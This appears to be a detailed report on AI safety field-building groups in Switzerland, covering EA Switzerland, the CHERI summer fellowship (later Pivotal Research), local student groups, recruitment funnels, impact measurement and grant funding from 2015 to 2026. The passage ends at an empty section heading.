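# Grassroots AI safety field-building and community groups in Switzerland

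## What AI safety field-building is and who does it in Switzerland

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Technical researchers study how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intended, how to understand what happens inside it, and how to find dangerous abilities before release. People in AI governance work on the rules around AI, from national laws and export controls on chips to agreements between states. Field-building means bringing people into a field and connecting them, rather than doing the field's research. It consists of talks, courses, mentoring, career advice, conferences and grants.

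Volunteers and a few paid organisers have built up AI safety field-building in Switzerland since 2015, mainly in Geneva, Zurich and Lausanne. Much of it grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history*, the people setting up that organisation coined the name in 2011. Part of the movement is most concerned with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a wider category that covers any risk of harm on a worldwide scale, including harm from which humanity would recover. The Swiss programmes treated AI as a GCR, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so a summer programme that trained AI safety researchers could also include somebody working on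 pathogens.

### Is the field short of workers?

AI safety is a small field that has grown fast. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that it had a few dozen full-time people in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical work grew from about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 600 in 2025, while non-technical work, including governance, grew from about 100 to 500.

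One reason to think this is still too few people is that the AI industry, according to 80,000 Hours, is growing faster than the safety field in both money and staff. Another is the claim that the best people in a field get far more done than their colleagues, so one strong recruit is worth several average ones. An AI safety job may draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers each. Employers sometimes hire nobody. If this is right, someone may do more good by helping one very able student into the field than by taking a research job.

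However, many of the field's research fellowships (paid programmes of some weeks in which a newcomer does a research project under a mentor) accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Some 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should complete one in 2026, around twice the number of people working in the whole field in 2025. MATS Research, which runs one of the leading fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise juniors. Without those supervisors, promising juniors have no positions to move into. 80,000 Hours also reports a shortage of organisers and operations staff. One American policy institute received thousands of applications for a fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for the job of helping to run it.

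AI safety seems to be short of experienced people and organisers, but it already has many juniors. A student group in Zurich or Lausanne mostly produces more juniors, at least at first.

Some of those making the case for field-building also have a stake in it. 80,000 Hours does field-building and takes money from Coefficient Giving (until recently called Open Philanthropy), the main funder of such work. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a Coefficient Giving staff member calls the work "extremely impactful" and lists 80,000 Hours among the grantees. Much of the evidence comes from the funder's own survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% of whom named a particular field-building project as one of the most important influences on their path. But the survey reached only people who had stayed in the field, and their memory of what influenced them does not prove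 that they would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

### From a public talk to a job

Field-builders often describe recruitment as a funnel or pipeline that many people enter and few complete. *Local Community Building Funnel and Activities* (konrad, 2018) presents one for EA Geneva. EA Switzerland's strategy (2024) uses a version from the Centre for Effective Altruism with five levels of involvement: audience, follower, participant, contributor and core. Someone hears of an event, subscribes to a group's calendar, joins a hackathon or helps organise something, does a research fellowship, and finally applies for a grant or a job. For a student interested in AI, the usual route is a public talk, an introductory course, a paper discussion group, a research fellowship, and then a job or a PhD.

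An introductory talk is meant to attract interest and point people to the next step. The *AI Safety Intro Evening* at ETH Zurich, the city's federal institute of technology, lasted an hour and a half and ended with a description of the six-week course that followed. Its listing shows 53 people attending. Many people who become interested are lost at this stage because nobody tells them where to learn more. This problem recurs in *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a field-builder's catalogue of where newcomers drop out. Jargon puts off others. Working professionals may never hear the talk, since much of the outreach happens on campuses and on YouTube.

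A course lasts several weeks and consists of set readings and discussion. It gives people a common vocabulary and lets them find out whether the subject interests them. The *AI Safety Fellowship* at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, had four sessions in March and April 2026 and 16 participants. It was not a research fellowship; introductory courses are often called "fellowships". Some courses are not exciting enough, and the field-builder who drew up the catalogue says that one such introductory programme delayed his own entry into the field by several months. Student groups are also fragile. They have trouble finding new leaders, and EA Switzerland describes a continual need to rebuild as each cohort of students leaves.

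People who have finished a course can join a paper group, where they read recent research together and meet others who already do such research. The organisers of Zurich AI Safety's *Paper Reading Group* recommend the course, or something like it, as preparation. One of its meetings drew 23 people, compared with 53 at the Zurich talk. In Lausanne, a meeting of Safe AI Lausanne's newer *AI Safety Reading Group* drew 7, compared with 16 on the course. The smaller numbers in the paper groups fit the funnel picture, but they come from separate events, and nobody tracked how many of the 53 people at the talk later came to read papers.

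The next step, a research fellowship, admits the fewest people. It gives a newcomer time, money and a mentor, and at the end a piece of research to show and somebody who can vouch for it. It also lets both sides test whether the person is good at research and likes it. Most applicants never get in, and some give up after one rejection, often because they applied first to the most selective programme. The catalogue recommends sending them to easier programmes first. It also mentions that the field loses some fellows who were never much concerned about the risks and use the training to get a job building AI.

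Completing a fellowship does not guarantee a job either, and some fellows go from one fellowship to the next. A commenter on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* says that each job attracts 300 to 500 applicants and that capable people eventually take other work because they need an income. Moving into AI safety can also be hard for people with experience elsewhere. In *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' work experience described it as the most complicated career change they had made.

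All of this comes from practitioners' experience. The catalogue expresses uncertainty about how much many of these losses matter and describes some as speculation by people who have run or completed programmes. It gives no drop-out rates.

EA Switzerland distinguishes a "question-first" route, where people start with the general aim of doing good and later settle on a cause, from an "answer-first" route, where they come for AI and perhaps discover effective altruism afterwards. Question-first recruits may find it easier to change career because they accepted the principle before the topic, but they may also put off choosing anything. Answer-first recruits get to concrete work sooner, but EA Switzerland worries that they may stick with a topic and stop asking whether their particular project does much good.

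### How to tell whether it works

Research output, such as papers, reports and code, is the easiest result to count. Placements, meaning the jobs and PhD positions that participants go on to take, are the next easiest. Both measures can be misleading.

Lena is finishing a master's degree in computer science at ETH Zurich. She has read about AI risk for two years and has already agreed with a professor on a PhD about the inner workings of language models. She takes the local course in spring, writes a paper during a research fellowship in summer, and starts the PhD in autumn. The organisers can truthfully report one paper and one placement, but Lena would have started the same PhD without them. Their counterfactual effect on her career, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme, is close to zero. They may still take credit for the paper, if she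 would not have written it otherwise, and for anything she learned sooner than she would have alone.

For a whole programme the sum is simple to write down. If *N* people take part, a share *p* of them enter the field, and a share *q* would have entered anyway, then

placements = *N* × *p*

counterfactual effect = *N* × (*p* − *q*)

Organisers can observe *p* but have to estimate *q* by asking participants what they would have done otherwise, comparing them with rejected applicants, or guessing.

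80,000 Hours works through a case of this kind with BlueDot Impact, a team of seven that runs AI safety courses. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join the field, that would still amount to nearly 100 careers, a lot for seven staff. However, the 10% is an assumption, chosen to look modest. It implies that about 900 of the 1,000 would have joined anyway, so *p* is about 14.3% and *q* about 12.9%. The estimated effect is the difference of 1.4 percentage points between *p*, which can be counted, and *q*, which nobody has observed. If the courses made people only 1% more likely to join, BlueDot would be responsible for about ten careers.

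Even a correct *q* doesn't account for the limited number of jobs. When a programme helps someone win a post with 300 applicants, the runner-up loses it, and the field gains only the difference in how well the two would do the job. 80,000 Hours argues that the gap between the best and second-best candidate is often large. This is plausible for senior posts, which sometimes stay empty, but less so for junior ones, since fellowships reject more than 97% of applicants.

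Field-building can also do harm. Field-builders may talk someone out of better work, or put off a capable person with a poor first impression. 80,000 Hours thinks these outcomes are much rarer than good ones, but concedes that people who never got involved are hard to survey. A few critics argue that the field as a whole has done harm, for instance by advertising how valuable AI could be, which would mean that recruiting more people makes things worse.

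Swiss organisers were slow to measure any of this. EA Switzerland was still building its monitoring and evaluation framework in July 2024.

### The Swiss groups

EA Geneva and EA Zurich merged to form EA Switzerland, the national association, which says it has about 200 active members and two full-time organisers. Local EA groups in Basel, Bern, Geneva, Lausanne and Zurich hold meetings and introduce newcomers to the movement's ideas. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) began as a project of EA Switzerland and ran a summer research programme from 2021 to 2023. Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) offers courses, paper discussions and public events to students, researchers and professionals. It seems to be the same group that the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists as the Zürich AI Alignment Group. Safe AI Lausanne (SAIL), the student group at EPFL, is a commission of EA Lausanne.

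### Dates, 2015 to 2026

- 13 October 2015: EA Geneva begins, by the account of EA Switzerland.
- 15 December 2015: an older association, also named Effective Altruism Switzerland, dissolves. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *ANBI Information* lists it as a predecessor of that Basel foundation; it is not today's EA Switzerland.
- 2016: EA Zurich starts. It later merges with EA Geneva.
- July 2017: EA Geneva takes on full-time staff, according to konrad.
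- About 2018: EA Geneva has working groups on AI safety and policy strategy.
- May 2021: the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-making fund within effective altruism, gives $34,064 for a six-week summer programme on GCRs for students in Switzerland, as the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report records. This becomes the first CHERI programme.
- December 2021: the next grant in the story is far larger. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021) report has $305,000 for EA Switzerland and PIBBSS, a summer fellowship in interdisciplinary AI alignment research.
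- 3 July to 27 August 2023: CHERI holds its last Swiss fellowship, in Geneva.
- 11 March 2024: SAIL brings EPFL professors and people from outside the university together for a panel, Safe AI Lausanne's *AI Horizons*.
- By early April 2024: CHERI changes its name to Pivotal Research.
- 1 July to 30 August 2024: Pivotal Research runs the fellowship in London.
- 2025: BlueDot Impact and ZAIS host the first Zurich AI Safety Day. Santos, mariuswenk and patrickwidmann (2026), in *Save the date*, count more than 200 participants and 20 organisations.
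- March 2026: SAIL opens its fortnightly reading group.
- 24 October 2026: date set for the first *EA Summit* in Geneva.
- 7 and 8 November 2026: date set for the Swiss AI Safety Days at ETH Zurich, the successor to the Zurich AI Safety Day, which Santos and colleagues planned for more than 300 people.

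## Effective altruism groups in Geneva, Zurich and Lausanne, and who pays

EA Geneva and EA Zurich began as separate city groups, in October 2015 and 2016 respectively. EA Geneva shares its early history with the Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity in Basel and London, but soon became a separate project. In an old profile on the LessWrong forum, EA Geneva said it had working groups on AI safety and policy strategy and wanted to do policy research on existential risk "from within Europe".

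Both groups were registered associations, and after the merger EA Geneva became the legal host of EA Switzerland. The national team now runs retreats and a career programme, while local organisers run most of the ordinary meetings.

### The city groups in 2026

In 2024, one of EA Switzerland's two organisers worked from Geneva and the other from Zurich, and each visited the other's city once a month. They estimated that more than 80% of the community came from abroad, and said it consisted mainly of professionals.

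In spring 2026 EA Zurich listed fortnightly lunches at a vegan canteen, a careers talk at ETH and a karaoke night. EA Zurich's *EAZ City Meetup* describes an open meetup on the 20th of every month, where national and local organisers tell people about upcoming retreats and conferences. None of these events was specifically about AI, which Zurich AI Safety covers in the city.

Geneva has two effective altruism groups, both called EA Geneva. The city group has a Signal chat and occasional events, and invites anyone who would like to organise something to get in touch. Many of its early members still live and work in the city. The other group is a student association at the University of Geneva. For the academic year 2025/26 it planned fortnightly lunches, a monthly discussion group and talks by outside speakers. Its spring calendar listed six events of its own. Two were about AI ("Preparing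 for Advanced AI" and an evening on AI and animal welfare), two were about careers, one was about psychology, and one was a climate relay.

The oldest group in the country now relies on students for its regular meetings. But in its 2024 strategy, EA Switzerland had hoped to find people who planned to stay in a city for years, train them as leaders and let them pass on what they knew. When a reader asked how this was going, an organiser replied that the national team had left it to the local groups and had not yet tried it nationally.

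EA Lausanne's AI work happens in Safe AI Lausanne. For spring 2026, EA Lausanne listed two events of its own, a discussion evening called "Is it becoming harder to be moral?" and a hike. The rest of its calendar consisted of national and international events. The largest Swiss one was a community weekend in Kandersteg, for which at least 58 people had registered, a good number for an association of 200.

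Since spring 2025 the national team has also run the Impact Cohort, a career programme held about three times a year. Each participant chooses one concrete goal and works on it for four weeks, with weekly reminders, a call with an organiser and a day in Zurich working alongside the other participants. People who make progress can join a smaller second phase, with more calls and closer checks on whether they follow through. Most participants are between 25 and 35.

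According to EA Switzerland's 2026 advert for a manager to run the programme, most of the career changes the programme has helped with were in AI safety. The advert does not give the number of career changes, or of participants who would have moved into AI safety anyway. The new manager is supposed to track outcomes and make the programme "genuinely data-driven", so it probably was not data-driven when the advert was written.

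### The 2024 strategy

EA Switzerland's strategy begins by defining effective altruism as a question, roughly how to do the most good, with no fixed answer. People on the "question-first" route tend to be generalists, and their groups are partly social circles. Those on the "answer-first" route are more often specialists and want something closer to a professional network.

The association then offers two kinds of activities, which it calls tracks. The general track has introductory talks and courses on effective altruism, and practice in forecasting and in criticising one's own views. The cause-specific tracks offer help for AI safety groups and similar projects, and talks on global catastrophic risks. Someone who came for the question would normally start on the general track, choose a cause and then move to a cause-specific track. Someone who came for AI would start with AI events and,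 EA Switzerland hopes, spend some time on the general track later.

On the general track a newcomer passes through all five stages of the funnel, and on the cause-specific tracks through four:

| Stage | General track | Cause-specific track |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Hears a talk on effective altruism at a Swiss university | Hears about an event on a global catastrophic risk |
| Follower | Subscribes to the newsletter, joins the online chat or comes to events | Subscribes to a cause group's calendar and comes to events, such as a Safe AI Lausanne roundtable |
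| Participant | Takes an introductory course or goes on a retreat | Joins an AI safety hackathon or a biosecurity course, or helps the organisers |
| Contributor | Helps run a local or national group, reads more and gets career advice | No separate stage |
| Core | Applies for grants or jobs at projects aligned with effective altruism | Applies for a grant, for example for independent research, or for a job at a relevant organisation |

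A person reaches the last stage of either track by applying for something, so a count of core members would include people rejected by every employer they applied to.

Excluding administration, which took up an unusually large part of the team's time in 2023, EA Switzerland planned to put 60% of its community-building effort into the general track and 40% into the cause-specific ones. It wanted to do about the same amount of career work on the general track as on the cause-specific ones. Some of the general track's share goes to discussing effective altruism itself and encouraging donations, while most of the cause-specific share goes to helping people into careers. Out of every 100 hours of community building, between about 20 and 40 would therefore go to career work on the general track, and a similar number on the cause-specific ones.

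EA Switzerland puts donations second because it thinks one career change does more good than one more Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away part of one's income. Ideally, more than 60% of its work would be general, but it wanted faster progress on particular causes.

### Recruiting people directly to AI safety

There are only two paid staff, so it matters whether an organiser spends an evening advertising AI safety or advertising effective altruism and letting people discover AI safety on their own.

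It is easier to interest people in a concrete problem than in a philosophy. Some lose interest in the abstract principles of effective altruism before they hear about any actual job, and an event on AI can attract students who would never go to one on effective altruism. In 2021, Adam Gleave, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, recommended a grant to an AI safety lab in Cambridge partly on related grounds. He noted that much of the field had come to AI safety through the influence of effective altruism, and so was missing the far larger number of AI researchers with no connection to the movement.

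FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was among the movement's biggest donors, collapsed in November 2022, and by 2024 EA Switzerland was also unsure whether effective altruism was a suitable brand for reaching the wider public. Meanwhile, people had become interested in the risks of AI independently of effective altruism. EA Switzerland concedes, citing Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, that introducing people to effective altruism first is probably not the most effective way to bring them into AI safety.

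EA Switzerland is concerned that answer-first recruits stop questioning their own projects. It also fears that people who identify with a topic will find it harder to admit they were wrong about it, and that a group of such people will reinforce one another's views. It expects a shortage of organisers too, because people who are happy to support whatever project seems best, regardless of its subject, more often come by the question-first route.

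In late 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund paid for PIBBSS, the interdisciplinary fellowship, which looked for people with strong backgrounds outside AI. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the grant, feared that people with little history in effective altruism or AI safety might leave after the summer. He supported it anyway, partly to find out how many would stay.

Nobody seems to have compared people recruited through general programmes with those recruited directly into AI safety, either on how long they stay in Switzerland's AI safety community or on what they achieve. The Impact Cohort offers a little evidence. It is open to people interested in global health, biosecurity or giving, but most of its career changes were in AI safety. That weakens the argument that general recruitment keeps a community's interests broad, and also the argument for recruiting directly, since a general programme seems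 able to produce AI safety careers. However, the cohort meets in an office advertised as a place for AI safety, at a time when AI is constantly in the news, so many participants may have been interested in AI before they applied.

### A legal host and an office

New projects often have no legal entity that can accept a grant, pay stipends and keep accounts, and EA Switzerland provided one for CHERI. CHERI's first grant, in May 2021, went to its organiser, Naomi Nederlof, and the second went to EA Switzerland. The second grant paid for four extra students whom other summer programmes had referred to CHERI because they were full (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*). CHERI had offered the students places but could not promise them stipends. Asya Bergal, who wrote up the grant, was unsure how good such a new programme would be, but thought that paying some students and not others could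 create an unhealthy atmosphere.

The PIBBSS grant also named EA Switzerland as a recipient, although the fellowship, which aimed to connect scholars from other disciplines with AI safety mentors, was not specific to Switzerland. In the fund's lists, later grants for both programmes went to individual organisers again, so it is hard to tell how long the hosting lasted. Hosting also involves paperwork, and EA Switzerland describes its administrative load as unpredictable but does not say how much of it came from other people's projects.

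The association's other service is an office in Zurich. For a time EA Zurich had a "Zurich Office" at Zeughausstrasse 31, where several people worked full time. EA Zurich's *Public Co-Working in the Zurich Office* invited others to join them on Thursdays, with prior approval because there were few desks. In June 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Switzerland*, the association received CHF 90,756 (about $101,426) for a coworking space in the city. Open Philanthropy, much of whose grant-making is funded by Good Ventures, intended the space for researchers and other professionals working on AI safety and other global catastrophic risks.

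The grant record gives neither the number of desks nor the length of the lease, so it is unclear how much office space the Zurich grant bought. In Toronto, Open Philanthropy paid about $135,378 for a one-year lease on a similar space for some 15 people, or roughly $9,000 a person. At that price, the Zurich grant would have rented space for 11 people for a year, though rents in the two cities may differ considerably.

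In 2026 the old address still housed a coworking space, PEAKS, which describes itself as serving effective altruism and AI safety and which EA Switzerland calls its Zurich office. PEAKS also hosts events. Its *Tuesday Writing Circle* offers nearly two hours of silent writing to people working on policy briefs, forum posts or theses connected with doing good, but not to students who only need to finish coursework. Its *Apocaloptimist Movie Night* advertised a public screening of a documentary about AI as a chance to meet people who work on the subject full time. EA Zurich holds its monthly meetup there, and ACX Zurich, a group for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, holds its *ACX Monthly Open Meetup* there for people with interests ranging from AI to ethics and economics.

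A student who comes for the film can therefore meet someone who works in AI safety, which is harder to arrange in a university seminar room. Neither the funder nor the association has published an evaluation of the space, so it is unclear whether the grant also led to more or better research.

### The grants

The known grants to these projects came from two funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund made four grants between 2021 and 2022. The largest of those to CHERI was $134,532 for stipends in 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Open Philanthropy then became CHERI's main known funder, and it continued to fund the fellowship after CHERI became Pivotal Research, with a grant in March 2024 (Good Ventures, *Pivotal Research*).

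| Date | Funder | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | Naomi Nederlof, first CHERI programme | $34,064 | Switzerland |
| July 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | EA Switzerland, four extra CHERI students | $11,094 | Switzerland |
| August to December 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | EA Switzerland and PIBBSS, research fellowship | $305,000 | Through Switzerland |
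| May 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | CHERI and Naomi Nederlof, student stipends | $134,532 | Switzerland |
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | CHERI, summer fellowship (two grants) | $286,500 | Switzerland |
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | EA Switzerland, Zurich coworking space | $101,426 (CHF 90,756) | Switzerland |
| March 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Pivotal Research, summer fellowship | $395,608 (CHF 354,860) | London |

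The total is $1,268,224. Only $567,616 (45%) was for work in Switzerland, with $466,190 for CHERI and $101,426 for the office. The other $700,608 went to PIBBSS, which EA Switzerland hosted, and to Pivotal's fellowship in London. Open Philanthropy set the Pivotal grant in Swiss francs, so Pivotal may still have had a Swiss bank account. Some of the PIBBSS money may also have been spent in Switzerland, but this isn't clear from the grant report.

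PIBBSS received a further $280,200 from the Long-Term Future Fund in June 2022 and March 2023. Both awards were in Nora Ammann's name, with no mention of EA Switzerland, so including them in the Swiss association's total would overstate the funding recorded as passing through it.

CHERI's known funding was $45,158 in 2021. It tripled in 2022, doubled in 2023 and rose another 38% in 2024, by which time the programme had left Switzerland.

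The total of $567,616 is also a minimum. The Long-Term Future Fund lets recipients opt out of public reports, and 52 did so between January 2022 and April 2023. More importantly, the table omits the salaries of EA Switzerland's two full-time organisers in Geneva and Zurich, which are paid every year and could easily exceed the one-off grant for the office. Dividing the total by the number of Swiss AI safety researchers would therefore underestimate the cost per researcher.

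### Dependence on one funder

Open Philanthropy directly supplied $387,926 of the money for work in Switzerland, or 68%. It also indirectly funded part of the rest through the Long-Term Future Fund, providing about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, according to Bergal and colleagues. Counting 45% of that year's CHERI grant as Open Philanthropy's raises its share to 79%, even if none of the fund's 2021 money came from Open Philanthropy. Bergal chaired the fund while working for Open Philanthropy, although she stressed that her views on grants were her own.

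The money for community building is at least as concentrated. It comes largely from the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Centre for Effective Altruism's Community Building Grants programme, in which EA Switzerland takes part. EA Switzerland says in its strategy that a single Open Philanthropy team provides 80 to 90% of the funding for these two programmes. That team aims to bring more people into work on global catastrophic risks. Its counterpart for global health gives little money to general effective altruism groups.

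EA Switzerland worries about how its funding affects its priorities. Open Philanthropy places a much higher monetary value on moving one person into work on existential risk than on moving the same person into work that helps people in the near term. Even if the Swiss organisers disagreed and taught only general principles, many of their recruits would probably still choose AI or biosecurity, because the same arguments have persuaded many people before them, and the funder would get much of what it wanted. The organisers ask whether this is legitimate. They answer that newcomers should think for themselves, and that the association should stay open to someone who reasons well and chooses something else.

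This is sincere, but it does little to limit the funder's influence. Organisers who report to a funder interested in catastrophic risk have an incentive to favour programmes that lead to AI safety careers, whatever they personally believe. But many members of effective altruism groups had concluded that AI was the most important problem before they received any funding for it. Most of the Impact Cohort's career changes were in AI safety, which fits either explanation.

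A community with one main funder is also vulnerable when that funder, or the movement around it, runs short of money. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants after available funding fell at the end of 2022. By the fund's own scoring, the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. The fund did not say whether CHERI's stipends were among them.

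Both funds have tried to become more independent of Open Philanthropy. Zhang (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy's employees gave up their leadership positions at the EA Infrastructure Fund to attract a wider range of donors, and that the fund began to favour general work on effective altruism over particular causes. The Long-Term Future Fund appealed to small donors in 2023, and Open Philanthropy added two dollars for every dollar they gave, up to a limit. Two-thirds of the money raised through this match therefore still came from Open Philanthropy.

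Switzerland has many people who could pay for such work. EA Switzerland sees room for well-paid professionals in technology and finance to support local projects, and says it would like to explore the idea, but it ranks donations below career changes. The funders' records up to 2024 show no Swiss donor taking over the cost of CHERI or the office.

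## How the CHERI summer research programme worked

CHERI paid students to spend part of a summer researching a global catastrophic risk, with an experienced researcher as a mentor. According to the EA Forum's *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative*, CHERI wanted to involve students, researchers and professors in reducing such risks by giving them skills, knowledge and a network.

The programme's funders seem to have cared more about the students than about their papers. Ozzie Gooen, who evaluated the first grant for the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote that such summer projects often didn't seem directly useful but could hint at more useful work later. Open Philanthropy categorised its grants for the fellowship as growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks.

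### From application to final project

Applicants had to bring their own research ideas. In 2022 they could either describe one project in one page or list five questions they might like to work on, which was probably easier for someone new to the field. Those who passed this round had an interview and filled in a survey, including a short essay, that tested their reasoning. In 2023 the first round was a few short tasks that took 60 to 90 minutes, and the second was a 20-minute interview. CHERI planned to send decisions within 12 days of the deadline and offered to try to decide sooner for anyone who couldn't wait.

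The organisers then looked for a mentor for each student. In 2022 they relied on the students' preferences and their own contacts, so a student with an unusual topic depended on the organisers knowing somebody suitable. Pivotal Research (2024) kept this order when it took over the fellowship, but added research managers who helped fellows improve their proposals and find mentors. A year later it reversed the order, and in Pivotal Research's *Applications Open* (2025) applicants choose from a list of mentors who have already decided which research directions they want to supervise. Pivotal Research argued that projects are then well scoped from the start, which suggests that some earlier projects had been too vague or too ambitious.

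Fellows worked on their projects for six weeks in 2021 and eight weeks in both 2022 and 2023. They probably met their mentors mostly online. When a reader asked about the move to London, Pivotal Research replied that access to mentors wasn't a big concern because it expected most mentor meetings to be virtual in either country. If so, fellows who attended in person mainly gained the company of other fellows.

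Projects had no common standard for being finished. Organisers who surveyed fellows in 2022 counted a project as finished if it met any success criteria specified at the start or, if there were none, if the fellow was happy with it as a complete piece of work.

### 2021: ten places and an unknown number of students

The first grant was meant to support up to ten students. If CHERI filled all ten places, it had about $3,400 for each.

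Gooen thought the grant was fairly safe in some ways, because EA Geneva had run in-person events without notable problems and ten students seemed manageable. It also seemed fairly risky in other ways, because the programme was new and planning was at an early stage. Some mentors had agreed to take part, but CHERI needed more, so Gooen used the public grant report to ask suitable readers to get in touch.

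Gooen was more uncertain about the students. Stanford and other universities had similar programmes that took applicants from all over the world, and a strong student in Zurich or Lausanne might well prefer one of those. Gooen didn't know how many promising students at Swiss universities would not go to a competing programme.

Gooen supported the grant partly because the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, was not running its summer programme in 2021. Gooen considered that programme good but too small. EA Geneva had also introduced a surprising number of notable researchers to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. But they typically left Geneva because the organisations working on it were elsewhere. And if the Swiss programme succeeded, effective altruism groups in other cities could copy it.

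The competing programmes sent CHERI its four extra participants that summer. The Long-Term Future Fund paid about $2,800 for each, including a share of the cost of a retreat. Bergal thought some students could learn a lot and become more involved just from having a somewhat structured place to do research. A new programme with little money could meet that modest standard.

At first, CHERI accepted students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad, including those starting or finishing a degree that year. Later it seems to have opened the programme to applicants from elsewhere in Europe, including the UK. Gooen's impression was that worldwide demand that summer was higher than anyone had expected. This made the programme easier to fill, but it also meant that filling it didn't show how many suitable students there were in Switzerland, which was Gooen's question.

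### 2022: eight weeks, mostly apart

The second programme ran from 4 July to 28 August 2022 and had 21 participants. Each received CHF 6,000, or about $6,000. CHERI had planned to pay much less, but raised the stipend to match those of the two most similar programmes, run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI). The SERI and CERI programmes lasted ten weeks, and all three paid about the same per week: CHF 750 at CHERI, $750 at Stanford and £560 (about $740) at Cambridge.

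However, the Cambridge programme was the better offer for anyone who had to pay rent. CERI (2022) gave its fellows free rooms in a college, food and travel on top of the stipend. CHERI paid for travel and accommodation only when the fellows met in person. A student living with their parents in Bern could save most of the CHF 6,000, while one renting a room in Zurich might have had little left.

CHERI planned for its fellows to spend the first five days and the final weekend together, eight days out of 56. It also offered two optional co-working events, and a small group of fellows arranged to stay together for longer. The fellows otherwise worked remotely. The organisers wanted to test whether a short time together would give fellows most of the benefits of a whole summer together. If it did, they could save a lot on housing.

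Stanford's programme was mostly remote, and SERI (2022) accepted international applicants only for the remote version because it couldn't help them get visas. In Cambridge, the fellows lived in the same college and worked in the same office. A student in Switzerland who wanted to meet other fellows in person therefore had little choice but CHERI or Cambridge, which was very hard to get into.

### 2023: a summer in Geneva

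CHERI held its third programme entirely in person, although the 2022 fellows had felt about as much part of a group as those who spent the whole summer together. Fellows lived in Geneva for the eight weeks and shared an office at what CHERI described as a policy hub, with access to the United Nations library. The stipend fell to $5,500, but accommodation was now free and CHERI helped with travel costs, so most fellows were probably better off than those of the year before. Researchers from around Europe gave talks and workshops.

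CHERI particularly wanted people interested in governance because it had close connections with policy organisations in the city, though it still expected several fellows to work on technical questions. The focus on governance was a sensible use of the location. Technical AI safety researchers could do the same work in Zurich or London, but few other cities have as many people working on international agreements.

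The programme was open to bachelor's, master's and PhD students in any discipline, to people about to start a degree, and to those who had graduated within the past year. It was designed for Swiss students but had become international. Applicants didn't need any connection to Switzerland, and CHERI offered to help with short-stay visas. The programme competed directly with the Existential Risk Alliance's eight-week fellowship in Cambridge, which ran from 3 July to 25 August (ERA, 2023), so nobody could do both.

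CHERI's announcement did not include the number of places, but later totals allow a rough estimate. By spring 2026, Pivotal Research (2026) had 129 alumni from seven cohorts. These presumably include CHERI's three, since Pivotal had called the 2024 fellowship its fourth. Subtracting the 21 participants in 2022, 15 places in 2024 and 38 in 2025 leaves 55 people for 2021, 2023 and the first cohort of 2026. If there were 14 students in 2021 and about 25 fellows in early 2026, about 16 people took part in 2023. This estimate could easily be off by five or more in either direction, but the Geneva programme is unlikely to have been much larger than the one before it.

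### How selective was it?

In 2022 it was much easier to get into CHERI than into the other two programmes:

| | CHERI | Stanford (SERI) | Cambridge (CERI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 80 | About 325 | About 650 |
| Participants | 21 | 33 | 24 |
| Participants as a share of applications | 26% | 10% | 3.7% |
| Applications per participant | 4 | 10 | 27 |
| Format | Partly in person | 12 in person, 21 remote | In person |

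CHERI had only four applications per place, so it couldn't be very selective. If one in 20 applicants to each programme had been exceptionally promising, CHERI would have had four such applicants for its 21 places, Stanford 16 for its 33, and Cambridge about 32 for its 24. Most of CHERI's fellows would therefore have come from the other 95% of applicants, even if its organisers had judged talent perfectly.

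But the share of exceptional applicants may have differed between programmes. CHERI relied on fairly targeted advertising, such as personal messages, online chat groups for effective altruists and a conference at Stanford. Cambridge also spent about £500 on LinkedIn and Facebook adverts, which may have brought in more people with only a passing interest, but its application included an essay that took about two hours, which should have put many of them off. CHERI could have filled its programme with exceptional applicants only if they made up about a quarter of its pool. That seems unlikely, though the admission rates alone can't rule it out.

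The percentages also compare applications with participants, so they leave out offers that applicants turned down. Someone with offers from both CHERI and Cambridge might well have chosen Cambridge, which provided free housing and a whole summer among colleagues. CHERI may therefore have made more than 21 offers and accepted more than 26% of its applicants.

The 80 applications don't measure Swiss interest in existential risk, because there is no breakdown of how many came from people in Switzerland. Some applicants probably also applied to the Stanford and Cambridge programmes, and Gooen's question from 2021 remained open.

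The fellowship later became about as selective as others in the field. Pivotal Research's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* takes its title from the organisation's estimate of its own rate, and in 2026 it gave a typical figure of about 3%. At that rate, a cohort of 25 would require more than 800 applicants, ten times as many as CHERI had in 2022. London may have attracted some of them, but far more people wanted to work on AI safety by then, so the fellowship would probably have become much harder to get into even if it had stayed in Geneva.

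### Choosing newcomers

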